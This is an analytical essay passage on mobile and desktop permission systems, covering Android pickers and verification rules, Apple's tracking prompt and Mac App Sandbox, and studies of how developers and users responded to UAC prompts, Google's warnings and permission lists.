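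Pickers solve this the same way as the system-drawn "open file" window suggested in Miller and Shapiro's work. When Ana taps "add photo", she selects two pictures in a window that the app can't read, and the app receives only those two. Apple introduced a photo picker like this in iOS 14 in 2020, and Google followed with Android 13 in 2022.

One-time permissions limit duration instead. iOS 13 added "Allow Once" for location in 2019, and Android 11 extended the idea to the camera and microphone a year later. When Ana closes the app, the permission soon ends. The disadvantage is more prompts, because the app must ask again next time. Android 17 has a location button intended to avoid this. Google's *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) gives the example of a user searching for a nearby café, who taps the button to share a precise location with the app while it is open.

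Developers had little reason to switch to a picker if a broad permission already worked. Google again responded with a store rule. Under the rule, described in Google's *Understanding restricted permissions with minimum scope alternatives*, apps that target Android 13 or later may request access to all photos or videos only if a picker can't support their main function, as with a gallery app. Google announced the policy in October 2023 and made it fully mandatory on 28 May 2025. It also made the photo picker available on phones running versions as old as Android 4.4, so developers didn't have to wait for customers to buy new phones.

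The contact picker in Android 17 comes with no such help for older phones. *Google Play Contacts Policy 2027 for Capacitor* (robingenz, 2026), a guide from a company that sells tools to app developers, explains that when a user chose a person in the older picker, the app got a display name but no phone number or email address. To read those, it needed permission for the entire address book. A developer who knew the workaround could avoid this by having the user pick a single phone number instead of a person. In Android 17, an app can specify which details it needs, such as an email address, and gets temporary access to only those details for the people the user picks.

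Google Play will enforce the narrower access for apps that target Android 17. Google first set a deadline of 28 October 2026, but its current policy timeline lists 27 January 2027. An app that only invites a friend or shares a file will have to use a picker, even if it has built its own contact list. Apps that match users with friends, back up contacts or act as AI assistants can apply to keep full access. Ana's messaging app could therefore still request the details of all her contacts if Google accepts the developer's explanation.

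Limits on editing contacts will take longer to arrive. Schenck (2026), in *Android is locking down permissions*, reported in October that an Android app with permission to edit contacts can currently alter all of them. Google planned to deliver the first parts of a narrower system in an update later in 2026, and its store rule follows on 25 August 2027.

Apple also makes an exemption for apps that had access to contacts before iOS 18, which keep full access after the update, according to Apple's *Accessing the contact store*. Users can now choose to share only some of their contacts, but this doesn't limit the apps they had already approved unless they change the setting.

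### App Tracking Transparency

Apple met organised opposition when it extended permission prompts beyond access to data on the phone to cover how companies used that data. App Tracking Transparency, introduced with iOS 14.5 in April 2021, requires an app to ask before it tracks a person across other companies' apps and websites, for example to target advertisements.

iOS can enforce only part of this. If Ana refuses, it gives the app a row of zeros instead of her phone's advertising identifier, a number that advertisers had used to recognise the same phone in different apps. But the app could still send her email address to a company that matches it with other records. iOS can't monitor what happens on outside servers, so Apple relies on its store rules to forbid this, although such rules had failed to stop Path.

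Facebook bought full-page newspaper advertisements against the plan in December 2020, arguing that it would hurt small businesses. Apple had already postponed the plan once to give developers more time, but it went ahead. In February 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, estimated that Apple's changes would cost it about $10 billion that year. Meta still kept its apps on the iPhone, a sign of Apple's considerable leverage.

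That leverage has critics. In March 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over how it introduced the feature. The authority accepted the aim of protecting privacy but objected that the rules made other companies show users several consent windows, which burdened small publishers most.

### Developer verification on Android

Google is now extending its control to apps from outside its store. In August 2025, *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* (Frey, 2025) announced that Android would require developers to register their apps and prove their identity to Google. The rule applies to certified devices, meaning phones with Google's approved version of Android. Frey compared it to an airport identity check, which is separate from the bag search. Google checks who made an app, but this doesn't change what the app can access.

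Frey justified the rule with a Google analysis that found over 50 times more malware from sources on the internet than on Google Play. The announcement did not specify whether this was a count of apps or a rate per installation, and Google runs the store that the comparison favors. The argument about repeat offenders is easier to assess. After Google removes a malicious app, an anonymous developer can publish another the next day, but a registered developer would need a new identity.

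The original plan covered every newly installed app in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand from September 2026. The rules that took effect on 30 September cover only apps from participating stores, including Google Play and those of Samsung and Xiaomi, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*. They will later extend to apps downloaded directly from the web, the source of the malware Google had cited. The worldwide rollout begins in January 2027 with the same seven stores and will reach all other sources over several months, according to a Google statement quoted by Simons (2026) in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*.

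Users will be able to opt out, but doing so will take at least a day. *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) described the procedure in March, after experienced users had asked for one. Ana would have to turn on the phone's developer mode, confirm that nobody is coaching her, restart the phone, wait a day and then prove her identity again. She could then allow unregistered apps for a week or indefinitely, with a warning each time she installs one. Google designed the delay to protect people when a scammer on the phone is frightening them into installing something. The restart ends the call, and the wait gives the victim time to talk to somebody else. Turning off UAC took only a few clicks, so a caller could have talked someone through it in a minute.

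Developers can also install apps from a computer without the wait, and apps that companies distribute to phones they manage are exempt from the rule, as Google's *Understanding Android developer verification* explains. Students and hobbyists can share apps with a limited number of devices without paying the $25 fee or showing government identification. Google raised that limit from 20 devices to 50, according to Pogorelec's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026).

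The Keep Android Open campaign says on its website that Google will block unregistered apps on every device "with no opt-out". That is wrong for users, who can opt out through the one-day procedure. It is closer to the truth for developers who refuse to register, since each new user would have to complete that procedure before installing their app. In a poll by the website Android Authority, 82% of respondents called the procedure overkill or said it made Android less open, though the site's readers are enthusiasts and unusually likely to sideload. Google says registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installations, so most people will never encounter the rule.

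## Macs: sandboxed apps, entitlements and privacy prompts

When Apple released a sandbox for ordinary Mac apps in July 2011, it faced two problems that phones had avoided from the start. Many Mac programs already relied on having the same access as their user, and their makers could sell them on the web instead of in Apple's store. Apple could require the sandbox in its store but only recommend it elsewhere, so the Mac is a good test of how much the requirement itself mattered.

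### The App Sandbox and its entitlements

*Introducing App Sandbox* (2011), a June talk to developers by Apple security engineer Krstić, gives Apple's reasons. Krstić called ambient authority an "unfortunate assumption" and traced it to Unix in 1971, when running a program on a computer required physically bringing it there on punch cards or tape. By 2011, people ran strangers' code whenever they opened a web page.

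Krstić compared the App Sandbox to seatbelts and airbags, which limit the harm once a crash has happened. He pointed out that a car does not ask the driver's permission to deploy the airbag, and he did not want the sandbox to depend on permission prompts either, because he thought the industry had trained people to ignore them.

A sandboxed Mac app starts with a private folder, its container, and little else. It can't use the network, the camera or the printer, or open the user's documents. Few apps would be useful like this. As The Eclectic Light Company's *sandboxes* (2026) points out, people expect an image editor to open and save pictures in their own folders. So the developer adds entitlements, which Apple's programming tool, Xcode, presents as a set of checkboxes and signs into the app. Ana's slideshow program could make do with this declaration, shown in simplified form:

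```
com.apple.security.app-sandbox: true
com.apple.security.files.user-selected.read-only: true
```

The first entry turns on the sandbox. The second lets the program read, but not change, files Ana selects. The declaration omits `com.apple.security.network.client`, so the program can't make outgoing connections and couldn't upload her photographs.

However, many developers request network access. *State of the Sandbox* (Blochberger, Rieck and colleagues, 2019) found the network entitlement in 65% of the sandboxed Mac App Store apps in its sample. Krstić told developers that they could not limit this entitlement to particular addresses. Users never see the declaration, but Apple's reviewers do, and they may ask why an app needs an entitlement.

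Krstić demonstrated the process with Adium, a popular chat program. He ticked the boxes for the address book, user-selected files and incoming connections, but Adium's contact list didn't appear because he had left out outgoing connections. Once he ticked that box, the program worked. When he repeated the demonstration in *The OS X App Sandbox* (Krstić, 2012), he said an attacker who took over Adium would get only the files exchanged in that session. He overlooked the address book. The attacker could read and upload that too, because the App Sandbox limits an app to its entitlements but can't stop the app from misusing them.

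### Choosing a file as permission

Suppose Ana clicks "Open" in the slideshow program. An unsandboxed Mac app draws the Open panel, the window that lists her files, so it needs access to all of them. For a sandboxed app, a separate system process outside the sandbox draws the panel, which looks the same to Ana. When she picks `beach.jpg`, macOS extends the program's sandbox to cover that one file. No permission prompt appears, because Ana has already chosen the file.

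This works only if Ana makes the choice herself, so macOS stops sandboxed apps from simulating mouse clicks or keystrokes. When she quits the program, it loses access to the photograph. An app that needs the same file or folder again, such as a mail program with a chosen downloads folder, can save a "bookmark", a cryptographic ticket that works only for that app and user. According to Apple's *Accessing files from the macOS App Sandbox*, choosing a folder also gives the app access to the folders inside it, with some exceptions.

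Apple called the process that draws the panel PowerBox. The name and the idea came from research on capability systems, in which a program can use only what it has been given, such as the two open files that `cat` received in Miller and Shapiro's example.

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended the idea from files to cameras, location and the clipboard. Its co-authors included Crispin Cowan, who had defended UAC's prompts at Microsoft. The operating system supplies a camera button that an app can place in its own window, and clicking it gives the app permission to take a picture. The app can't draw over the button, which becomes active only after it has been fully visible in the same place for 200 milliseconds, so the app can't move or reveal it just as the user clicks. In two user studies, with 139 and 186 people, the design matched users' expectations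 better than existing systems did. The location button in Android 17 works on the same principle.

The Open panel is less convenient when an app needs many files. In *Accessing linked files when sandboxed*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a programmer complained that users would have to approve each image a document referred to separately. An app can avoid this by asking once for a large folder. *Sandboxed app loses iCloud Drive access mid-session on macOS 26*, a 2026 post on the same forum, describes a file manager whose users select their home folder or the whole disk at launch. They still choose in the Open panel, but the app gets much of the access the sandbox was meant to withhold.

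### The store's deadline

The Mac App Store opened in January 2011 without a sandboxing rule. That June, in *App Sandbox and the Mac App Store*, Krstić (2011) told developers that every app they submitted from November would have to use the sandbox. He had said in his first talk that the sandbox mostly enforced rules the store already had. Apple offered temporary exceptions for apps that could not work in the sandbox. These entitlements allowed specific actions that the sandbox otherwise blocked, such as reading files the user had not picked or sending Apple events, the messages Mac programs use to control one another. Developers had to justify each exception.

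On 2 November, Apple moved the deadline to 1 March 2012. MacRumors' *Mac App Store Sandboxing Requirement Pushed to March as Uncertainty Looms* (2011) listed the kinds of apps at risk, including backup programs, file-transfer programs and remote controls for iTunes. The journalist Jason Snell feared that the store would become "a wasteland of arcade games and one-trick-pony apps". OSNews quoted the developer Daniel Jalkut, who thought his colleagues would like the sandbox better if it weren't so clear that their apps would lose features.

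Apple said it was requiring Mac App Store apps to be sandboxed because most Mac users had never had malware and it wanted to keep it that way (Claburn, *Apple Neuters Mac App Store Software*, 2011). In February 2012 it postponed the rule again, to 1 June, saying that developers needed time to use new entitlements (MacRumors, *Apple Extends Deadline for Sandboxing of Mac App Store Apps*, 2012). Apps already in the store could stay there without a sandbox and still receive bug fixes, according to Apple's answers to developers in *Sandbox Deadline* (2012) on Michael Tsai's blog.

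By then Atlassian had decided to withdraw SourceTree, a free program for managing versions of source code. Atlassian's *Between a rock and a hard place* gives the reasons. A sandboxed SourceTree could not use login keys already set up on the Mac, or let people type in a folder's location instead of browsing to it. It needed a temporary exception to open a project in Terminal, the Mac's command-line program. It would also lose access to most of its listed projects after every restart. Apple documented a remedy for this last problem, the bookmarks described above, just after the post appeared.

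Atlassian did not want to depend on exceptions that Apple had promised to remove. It also worried that competitors outside the store would offer a better product. Krstić's assurance about existing rules did not fit Atlassian's case, because Apple had already approved the features Atlassian stood to lose. Even so, Atlassian called sandboxing "a good idea" and objected only to Apple's version of it.

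When Krstić spoke to developers again in June 2012, he joked that many of them had brought pitchforks. He defended the limits on Apple events by explaining that a program able to control Terminal could escape any restriction. He also presented safer replacements. Apple's Mail, for example, would let an approved app open a new message but not send it. An app could also run unrestricted scripts from a special folder, but only the user could put scripts there.

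Sandboxing was not always the main reason developers left the Mac App Store. Bare Bones Software withdrew its text editor BBEdit in 2014, but Six Colors (2014) reported that Bare Bones founder Rich Siegel said sandboxing was not the reason. Panic, another well-known Mac developer, did blame sandboxing that year when it released its web editor Coda 2.5 outside the store.

Both companies returned to the store after Apple revised it in 2018, according to Snell's *BBEdit is back in the Mac App Store*. Bare Bones credited changes to macOS that let the store version work fully, in a statement reproduced in Daring Fireball's *BBEdit Returns to the Mac App Store* (2019). BBEdit's return is a success for the store rule but less clearly one for least privilege, because the sandboxed app prompts its user for broad access to files (MacRumors, 2019).

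### What developers did when they had a choice

Blochberger and colleagues launched 8,366 free apps from Apple's store and 4,672 from MacUpdate, an independent download site, and checked whether macOS was running each one in a sandbox. In Apple's store, 93.5% of the apps were sandboxed, and almost all the others dated from before the deadline. On MacUpdate, 10.9% were sandboxed.

The two sites may attract different kinds of apps, so the 173 apps that appeared on both are better evidence. Of these, 94 used the sandbox only in the store version, 53 used it in both versions and 26 in neither. Some MacUpdate copies may have been older, but many developers seem to have used the sandbox only where Apple required it. Xcode already turned it on by default in new projects, and a developer selling elsewhere could turn it off without losing any customers.

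In *R+R*, Pastukhova, Synytsia and Stulova repeated the study in 2024 at MacPaw, a Mac software company. They found the sandbox in 99.1% of store apps, 26.1% of MacUpdate apps and 17.8% of open-source apps. The increase on MacUpdate is uncertain because the tests worked on only 564 apps, about a quarter of those they had selected from the site.

Apple's temporary exceptions to the sandbox stayed in use for years, and Apple set no end date for them. Google's exemptions for old Android apps, by contrast, ended after two or three years, at least in its store. Few store apps used even the most popular of Apple's exceptions, which lets an app control other programs. Blochberger and colleagues found it in 3.2% of apps, and Pastukhova and colleagues found it in 3.8% five years later.

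Once developers had to use the sandbox, they mostly seem to have requested reasonable entitlements. Blochberger and colleagues inspected the apps with the most entitlements or the most unusual combinations of them and found nothing suspicious. But app updates added more than twice as many entitlements as they removed.

The researchers also found six store apps that declared the sandbox but ran without it. Their entitlement files began with an invisible text-format marker that macOS failed to process, so it started the apps with no restrictions, the opposite of a fail-safe default. Anyone could have used this bug to get an unsandboxed app into the store until Apple fixed it in macOS 10.13.5.

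### Protections for apps from outside the store

Apple couldn't apply its store rules to Mac apps distributed outside the store, so it built other protections into the operating system. The first was Gatekeeper, which arrived with OS X Mountain Lion in 2012. By default, it blocked downloaded apps unless they came from the store or were signed by a developer registered with Apple.

Apple announced Gatekeeper that February, so it was not a reaction to the Flashback outbreak in April. Flashback, a piece of malicious software, infected around 700,000 Macs, according to a column published by USENIX, a computing association. After Flashback, Apple did stop advertising that the Mac "doesn't get PC viruses", according to MacRumors' *Apple Scales Back Marketing Language on OS X Security Following Flashback* (2012).

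Krstić explained that Gatekeeper is meant to stop people from installing malware by accident, while the sandbox limits the damage when a legitimate app has a flaw. An app that passes Gatekeeper's check can still run with all of its user's access.

System Integrity Protection, added in 2015, stops programs from changing protected parts of macOS, even if they run with full administrator rights. To turn it off, Ana would have to restart her Mac in recovery mode, which is much more trouble than clicking through an elevation prompt.

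In 2018, Apple introduced notarization, in which developers outside the store send their apps to Apple for an automated malware scan. From macOS Catalina (2019), Gatekeeper by default refused to open new apps that had not passed the scan. Pastukhova and colleagues report that since macOS Ventura (2022), Gatekeeper has checked apps at every launch, not only the first. Users can override a refusal, but in 2024 Apple removed the shortcut for this, so they have to use the System Settings app. Gatekeeper relies on a label that web browsers attach to downloads, which programs fetched with command-line tools often lack.

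Notarized apps must use the hardened runtime, which blocks common ways of injecting code into a running app. It also made apps outside the store declare entitlements for a few resources, such as the camera and the address book. If an app lacks the entitlement, macOS refuses access without prompting the user. Unlike the App Sandbox, the hardened runtime does not restrict access to the user's files or the network.

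### Privacy prompts

Apple turned to permission prompts, the method Krstić had criticised, to protect the user's own data. Mountain Lion already showed a prompt before an app read the user's contacts. macOS Mojave (2018) added prompts for the camera, the microphone and the photo library, among other things, and Catalina extended them to the screen and the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders. These prompts apply to unsandboxed apps too. When a person opens a document through the Open panel, macOS still treats the choice as permission and doesn't show a prompt.

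File prompts reverse the sandbox's fail-safe default, because an unsandboxed app can open any of the user's files except those in locations Apple has listed. The slideshow program can read Ana's photographs without a prompt if she keeps them in a folder she created at the top level of her home folder.

Some permissions are also very broad. Commands typed into Terminal generally share Terminal's permissions, so allowing one command to read the Documents folder also allows later ones to read it, including a coding agent run from Terminal. Since macOS 14 (2023), an unsandboxed app has needed permission to read another app's container. But according to Apple's documentation, one approval covers every sandboxed app's container until the app that received it quits.

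Complaints about the number of prompts began while Catalina was still in testing. A July 2019 post on Michael Tsai's blog was titled "Annoying Catalina Security Features". Critics compared the prompts to those of Windows Vista, which Apple had mocked in its "cancel or allow?" commercial.

The dispute resumed in August 2024, when a test version of macOS Sequoia asked people every week whether an app could keep recording the screen. A recurring prompt can expose an app secretly installed to spy on the Mac's owner, but it annoys people who take screenshots every day. Apple made the prompt monthly before the September release, and an October update reduced the prompts further for apps people used regularly. Apps could avoid them by using a system window in which the user picks what to share. Like Microsoft with UAC, Apple was using prompts partly to give developers a reason to change their apps,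 but it also had a less intrusive method ready for them.

### Which apps the protections cover

| Protection | Software it covers | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| System Integrity Protection | All software | The user turns it off in recovery mode |
| Gatekeeper and notarization | Apps with the download label | The user approves the app in System Settings |
| Privacy prompts | All apps, but only for listed folders, devices and data | The user grants access, or the app uses files elsewhere |
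| Hardened runtime | Notarized apps | The developer declares exceptions |
| App Sandbox | New store apps, and others whose developers choose it | The developer sells outside the store |

By default, macOS protects itself from almost all software, but it protects most of the user's files only from sandboxed apps. If Ana gets her slideshow program from the store, it can open the photographs she picks, or her Pictures folder if Apple has accepted an entitlement for that. If she downloads it from the developer's website, it can probably read many more of her files and send them anywhere. The two versions may look identical, so to find out which one she has, she would have to open Activity Monitor, the Mac's list of running programs, and turn on the "Sandbox" column, which is hidden by default.

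## What software makers did: measurements from Windows and Google Play

Many Mac developers used the sandbox only where Apple's store required it. Microsoft and Google tried other ways to make developers ask for less access: prompts that annoyed a program's users, private warnings, a new permission system that developers could postpone adopting, and a ban. Figures exist for all four, but most come from the company whose policy they measure.

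### Programs that caused UAC prompts

Microsoft could check whether UAC's prompts were changing developers' habits because some Vista users had agreed to send it anonymous data. Fathi reported that 775,312 different programs and tasks caused prompts in Vista's first several months. By August 2008, the number had fallen 78%, to 168,149.

The share of sessions with at least one prompt fell much less, from 50% to 33%. Both results can be true because a few programs caused most of the prompts, so hundreds of thousands of obscure ones could stop causing them without most people noticing. Digital Trends quoted Cross, the Microsoft manager who said UAC was there to annoy users, as attributing 80% of prompts to ten applications, some of them Microsoft's.

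Developers repairing their software is only one possible reason for the fall. People install programs and change settings most when a computer is new, and Fathi acknowledged that prompts become rarer as it ages. In early 2007 every copy of Vista was new, but by August 2008 many were over a year old. The first count may also cover a longer period than the second, in which case it would include more programs that people rarely use. And people who turned UAC off, probably those whose programs had caused the most prompts, stopped seeing them.

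Microsoft also removed prompts itself, so prompts can become rarer without outside developers changing their code. Before Vista's release, eWeek quoted the manager in charge of UAC as writing that "there are simply too many elevations", and reported that Microsoft would add compatibility fixes. Those fixes came too early to explain a fall in prompts that began after the release. But Vista's first service pack cut the prompts from some common Windows operations, such as copying files, and Windows 7 merged several kinds of prompt, according to Microsoft's *What's New in User Account Control*.

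The best evidence that outside developers changed their programs comes from the 50 most frequent prompts. Windows components accounted for 17 of these in the original Vista and 29 after the service pack, even though Microsoft had been reducing its own prompts. Other software's count therefore fell from 33 to 21. People run fewer installers as their machines age, which could explain part of this drop, but they also change fewer Windows settings. It seems likely that many developers fixed their programs, though how much of the 78% was due to them is unknown.

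Windows itself still caused about 40% of all prompts. However hard the prompts pressed other companies, only Microsoft could fix those.

### Google's warnings about unusual permissions

In August 2017 Google began privately warning developers whose apps requested permissions that similar apps did not request. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019), written entirely by Google employees, describes the system and its results.

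Software cannot easily determine whether an app needs a permission. An automated test may never reach the feature that uses the permission, and a tool that reads the app's code will miss any code the app downloads later. Developers may not know either, because many permissions come with ready-made code they added, such as an advertising library. Google therefore compared each app with its competitors.

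Suppose the developer of Ana's slideshow app requests access to her calendar. Google's system represents every app as a vector of 200 numbers, which it learns from the app's name, category and description and from which apps people click on together in the store. Apps with similar descriptions get similar vectors. The system compares two vectors *u* and *v* using cosine distance, 1 − (*u*·*v*)/(|*u*||*v*|), which is zero when they point in the same direction. Gmail's closest neighbour, another email app, was 0.41 away, while a chess app was 0.85 away.

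The 150 to 200 nearest apps become the slideshow app's peers. At first, Google warned the developer if fewer than 1% of the peers requested the same permission. With 200 peers, that meant at most one peer requested it. In September 2018, Google raised the threshold to 3%.

The warning appeared in a report on automated tests that developers could run before publishing. It included the threshold, the number of similar apps that had dropped the permission, and a statement that users prefer apps with fewer permissions and that requesting unnecessary ones "can affect your app's visibility on Google Play". Developers could ignore the warning, but it would reappear with the next version. Peddinti and colleagues presented it as a nudge rather than a punishment, but a developer who depends on the store for customers could easily read the sentence about visibility as a threat.

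By the end of February 2019, Google had issued warnings about 28,446 permissions in 19,215 apps, and developers had removed at least one permission from 59% of those apps. They removed 5,725 (20%) of the permissions named in the warnings and another 45,866 that no warning had mentioned, perhaps because the warnings made them look through the whole list. Responses also depended on the permission. Developers removed camera access from only 7% of the apps with a warning about it, compared with 65% for access to the phone's list of accounts.

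The study had two control groups, but Google did not assign apps to them at random. One contained about 12,000 apps that also requested unusual permissions but whose developers did not receive the test report. Developers removed permissions from 45% of these apps. The other contained over a million apps with no unusual permissions, and developers removed permissions from 9% of them.

The 12,000 apps are the fairer comparison, since an app with odd permissions has more to remove. Compared with them, the warning added 14 percentage points. The warned apps also removed more permissions on average, 2.7 per app against 1.7. These differences may not be due to the warning, because developers who use Google's test report may maintain their apps more carefully than those who don't. Google's summary for developers, *Helping Developers with Permission Requests* (Peddinti, Taft and colleagues, 2020),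 gives the nearly 60% figure but leaves out the 45%.

### Apps that postponed runtime permissions

Mayya and Viswanathan (2019), in *Delaying Informed Consent*, studied which apps kept a low target API level and so avoided Android 6.0's runtime permissions. They installed 13,599 of the most popular apps on emulated phones. Every month from April 2016 to March 2018, they updated the apps and recorded each one's target level and permissions.

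They also sorted the apps into narrow groups by description, and counted a permission as essential if more than 75% of the apps in a group requested it. By this standard, the average app requested 3.5 sensitive permissions, of which 2.7 were non-essential. The test is harsh, because access to contacts would count as non-essential even if half of all navigation apps used it to let people send their location to a friend from the address book. Google's warnings covered only permissions that almost no similar app requested.

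Apps with more non-essential permissions tended to wait longer, while the number of essential ones made no difference. Apps that could read text messages, the call log or the phone's identity also tended to wait, while apps that used the camera tended to move sooner. The reason for a camera request is clear when someone taps a photo button, but it is harder to think of a good moment to ask for the call log.

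Mayya and Viswanathan checked whether these developers were slow with every update by looking at Android 5.0 and 5.1, which did not have runtime permissions. They found that apps with many permissions had not been slower to adopt those versions. The check is imperfect because the earlier versions gave apps new kinds of access, such as a history of which apps a person had used, which developers of apps that collect a lot of data would have wanted. Still, both results are consistent with developers waiting to keep their access. Maryland Today's *For App Developers, Bad Behavior Doesn’t Pay* reported that some had delayed "just so they could continue to harvest and sell" personal data, although the researchers had tracked permissions and not sales.

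To estimate the effect of upgrading, Mayya and Viswanathan paired 2,628 apps that upgraded with 2,628 similar ones that had not. The upgraded apps requested 0.16 fewer non-essential permissions on average, about 6% of the usual number. When the researchers instead compared them with apps that upgraded later, the drop was only 0.04. Ratings rose by about 0.1%, or 0.004 of a star for an average app, a gain for which few developers would give up valuable data. Apps that upgraded late gained even less.

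Mayya and Viswanathan (2025) later published a revised version of *Delaying Informed Consent* in *Management Science*. It reports more serious harm from waiting, with a significant loss of downloads as well as ratings, which developers could only partly make up by updating their apps in other ways. Developers were more likely to wait if their apps showed advertisements and requested too many permissions.

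*To Upgrade, or Not to Upgrade?*, a summary from Mayya's business school, NYU Stern, attributes the losses partly to Google, whose algorithms made apps that had not upgraded less visible in the store, and partly to users, who increasingly noticed when an app gave them no chance to refuse.

Until Google announced its deadline in December 2017, late in the study, developers were postponing a change that had no final date.

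### The restriction on text messages and call logs

Google gave developers much less time in October 2018, when it restricted access to text messages and call logs. It had created these permissions so that people could replace the phone's built-in calling or messaging app, but many developers had used them for other purposes. A shopping app, for instance, might read a customer's messages to find the code it had just sent to confirm a phone number.

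Bankhead (2018) announced a Google Play rule that only the app a user had chosen as the default for calls or text messages could access call logs and text messages. Google would start enforcing the rule after 90 days. It pointed developers to narrower methods for common tasks. For example, a shopping app could use a special service for verification codes, and an app that invited friends by text could open the user's messaging app with the invitation already written.

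Google soon allowed more exceptions. Developers could apply for one by submitting a form. Reviewers considered, among other things, whether an average user would understand why the app needed full access and whether a narrower method existed. Bankhead (2019) reported in *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes* that tens of thousands of developers had changed their apps or submitted the form by mid-January 2019. Google began removing apps whose developers had done neither, and gave those who had submitted the form until 9 March to comply or win approval.

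In April 2019, Samat reported in *Improving the update process with your feedback* that the number of apps with access had fallen by more than 98%. Most of the affected apps had switched to another method or dropped a minor feature. Ahn wrote in *How we fought bad apps and malicious developers in 2019* (2020) that the remaining 2% needed the data for their core function.

Samat acknowledged that the rule had ended features "that many users found valuable". Developers complained about a confusing form, slow appeals and decisions that seemed automated. Android Authority's *Google promises quicker and more detailed Play Store decisions for developers* (2019) cites the dispute over Tasker, an app that automates tasks on a phone.

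The ban was bound to produce a large fall, because Google decided which apps could keep the permission. The 98% figure does show that very few apps could convince Google's reviewers that they needed full access. Google did not publish the number of apps behind the percentage, or how many left the store instead of adapting. The figure also leaves out apps from other sources, which the rule did not cover.

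### Annoyance, comparison, deadline and ban

| Method | Measured result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Annoyance: UAC prompts | 78% fewer programs and tasks caused prompts | None |
| Comparison with peers: Google's warnings | 59% of warned apps removed a permission | 45% of similar apps without a warning did so |
| Postponable change with a late deadline: Android 6.0 | Apps that upgraded requested about 2–6% fewer non-essential permissions | Similar apps that had not upgraded |
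| Ban: text messages and call logs | Over 98% fewer apps had access | None |

These percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods, which also suit different circumstances. In 2007, Microsoft had no store through which it could ban badly written Windows programs. Prompts let it pressure developers it had never heard of, but they also annoyed its customers.

Warnings are easy to issue, and they still allow an app to request an unusual permission for a legitimate reason. But they cannot correct a bad practice that is common among similar apps. If one in ten slideshow apps requested calendar access, none of their developers would get a warning about it.

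The Android 6.0 study ended in March 2018, five months before Google's deadline took effect for new apps, so it has no data on what the deadline achieved. Its findings do suggest that Google should have announced a deadline earlier, because the developers with the most unnecessary access were the most likely to hold out. Mayya and Viswanathan likewise warned against long or indefinite grace periods.

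The ban worked fastest. The 98% fall came about six months after the announcement. But Google needed control of the main store, enough staff to review exceptions, and narrower methods that developers could switch to. Without those methods, it would have had to allow many more exceptions or break many more apps.

The effect of any one method is hard to isolate because both companies combined methods. Google's comparison with peers included a hint about visibility, and Google lowered the visibility of apps that put off moving to Android 6.0. The text-message ban took effect during the last months of the warning study, so it may account for some of the permissions that developers removed, whether or not they had been warned.

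A randomised experiment could separate these causes. Google could show the warning to half the developers who qualify for it, or leave the sentence about visibility out of half the warnings. Peddinti and colleagues suggested testing different versions of the warning. When a change affects only one platform, researchers can use another platform as a stand-in for a control group. Cheyre's *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* compares similar apps in Apple's store and Google Play before and after Apple introduced its tracking prompt. The comparison works only if Apple's rule did not also change what developers did on Android.

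Even a perfect experiment of this kind would only count requests for access. A developer who deletes a permission the app never used lowers that count without changing what the app collects.

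## How people answer permission prompts: surveys, experiments and field data

Developers choose which permissions to request, and users decide whether to approve them. A prompt can put pressure on developers even if nobody reads it, because it annoys their customers. But it helps users only if they can tell good requests from bad ones.

### Nine in ten UAC prompts approved

Home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of UAC prompts in the original Vista and 91% after its first service pack, according to Microsoft's data. Fathi wrote that Microsoft was "obviously concerned" that people were answering out of habit because they saw so many prompts.

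Fathi described a laboratory study in which only 13% of participants could give specific details about why a Vista prompt had appeared. Some didn't remember seeing one. When Microsoft tested new designs for Windows 7, 83% could explain the prompt. Participants liked that the new versions showed where a file came from and asked "a meaningful question". Fathi did not say how many people took part, or whether those who understood the prompts made better decisions. Someone may know that a prompt appeared because they are installing a game and still not know whether the game is safe.

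Motiee (2011), in *Towards supporting users in assessing the risk in privilege elevation*, a University of British Columbia thesis, studied 45 Windows Vista and Windows 7 users, all of whom used administrator accounts. Of these, 91% knew that a standard account would restrict what they could do, but not what it would protect them from. Motiee judged that 69% either did not use the UAC prompts or did not respond to them correctly. Although the group was small, this is stronger evidence of a problem than Microsoft's approval rates, because it counts mistakes and not just approvals.

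Motiee still thought the prompts could help and asked another 48 people what a prompt should tell them. The most useful items included the program's name and origin, the changes it would make and the result of a virus scan. Motiee recommended showing only the items relevant to the situation, since people would soon stop reading a prompt that always listed everything.

### Telling care from reflex

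A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. Most prompts follow something the user has just done, such as opening an installer, so approving is usually the right answer. Suppose three people each receive 1,000 requests, of which 999 are harmless and one is harmful:

| How the person answers | Overall approval rate | Chance of approving the harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every request and judges it correctly | 99.9% | 0% |
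| Approves everything | 100% | 100% |
| Refuses one request in ten at random | About 90% | 90% |

The first two people approve requests at almost the same rate, but one offers perfect protection and the other offers none. The third would probably approve the harmful request, even though having the lowest approval rate might make that person look the most cautious.

Researchers would have to plant requests known to be harmful among ordinary ones, and compare the approval rates, to tell whether people answer prompts carefully or by reflex. People who answer by reflex will approve both kinds equally often, while careful people will approve far fewer of the harmful ones. The planted requests have to be rare, because people become suspicious if half of the prompts they see are dangerous. They also need to contain a clue a careful person could notice. Response time is weaker evidence, since an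 experienced user may recognise a familiar installer in a second.

Microsoft's approval rates don't separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so they fit either explanation. Approval rates for coding agents have the same problem. The fact that some people couldn't say why they had seen a prompt is better evidence of inattention.

### The list that Android users didn't read

In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether anyone read the list of permissions that Android then showed before each installation. They surveyed 308 Android users online and met 25 others in a coffee shop, where each participant installed a coupon app on their own phone while describing what they were doing. The researchers waited until the end to reveal that they studied security.

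In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they downloaded an app. Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess in the coffee shop, four (17%) looked. Ten others knew the permissions list existed, and the remaining ten did not, even though they had all installed apps before. Three of those who knew about it said they used to read it but had stopped. About 90% of apps showed a permission warning at the time, so the list did little to distinguish a suspicious app from an ordinary one.

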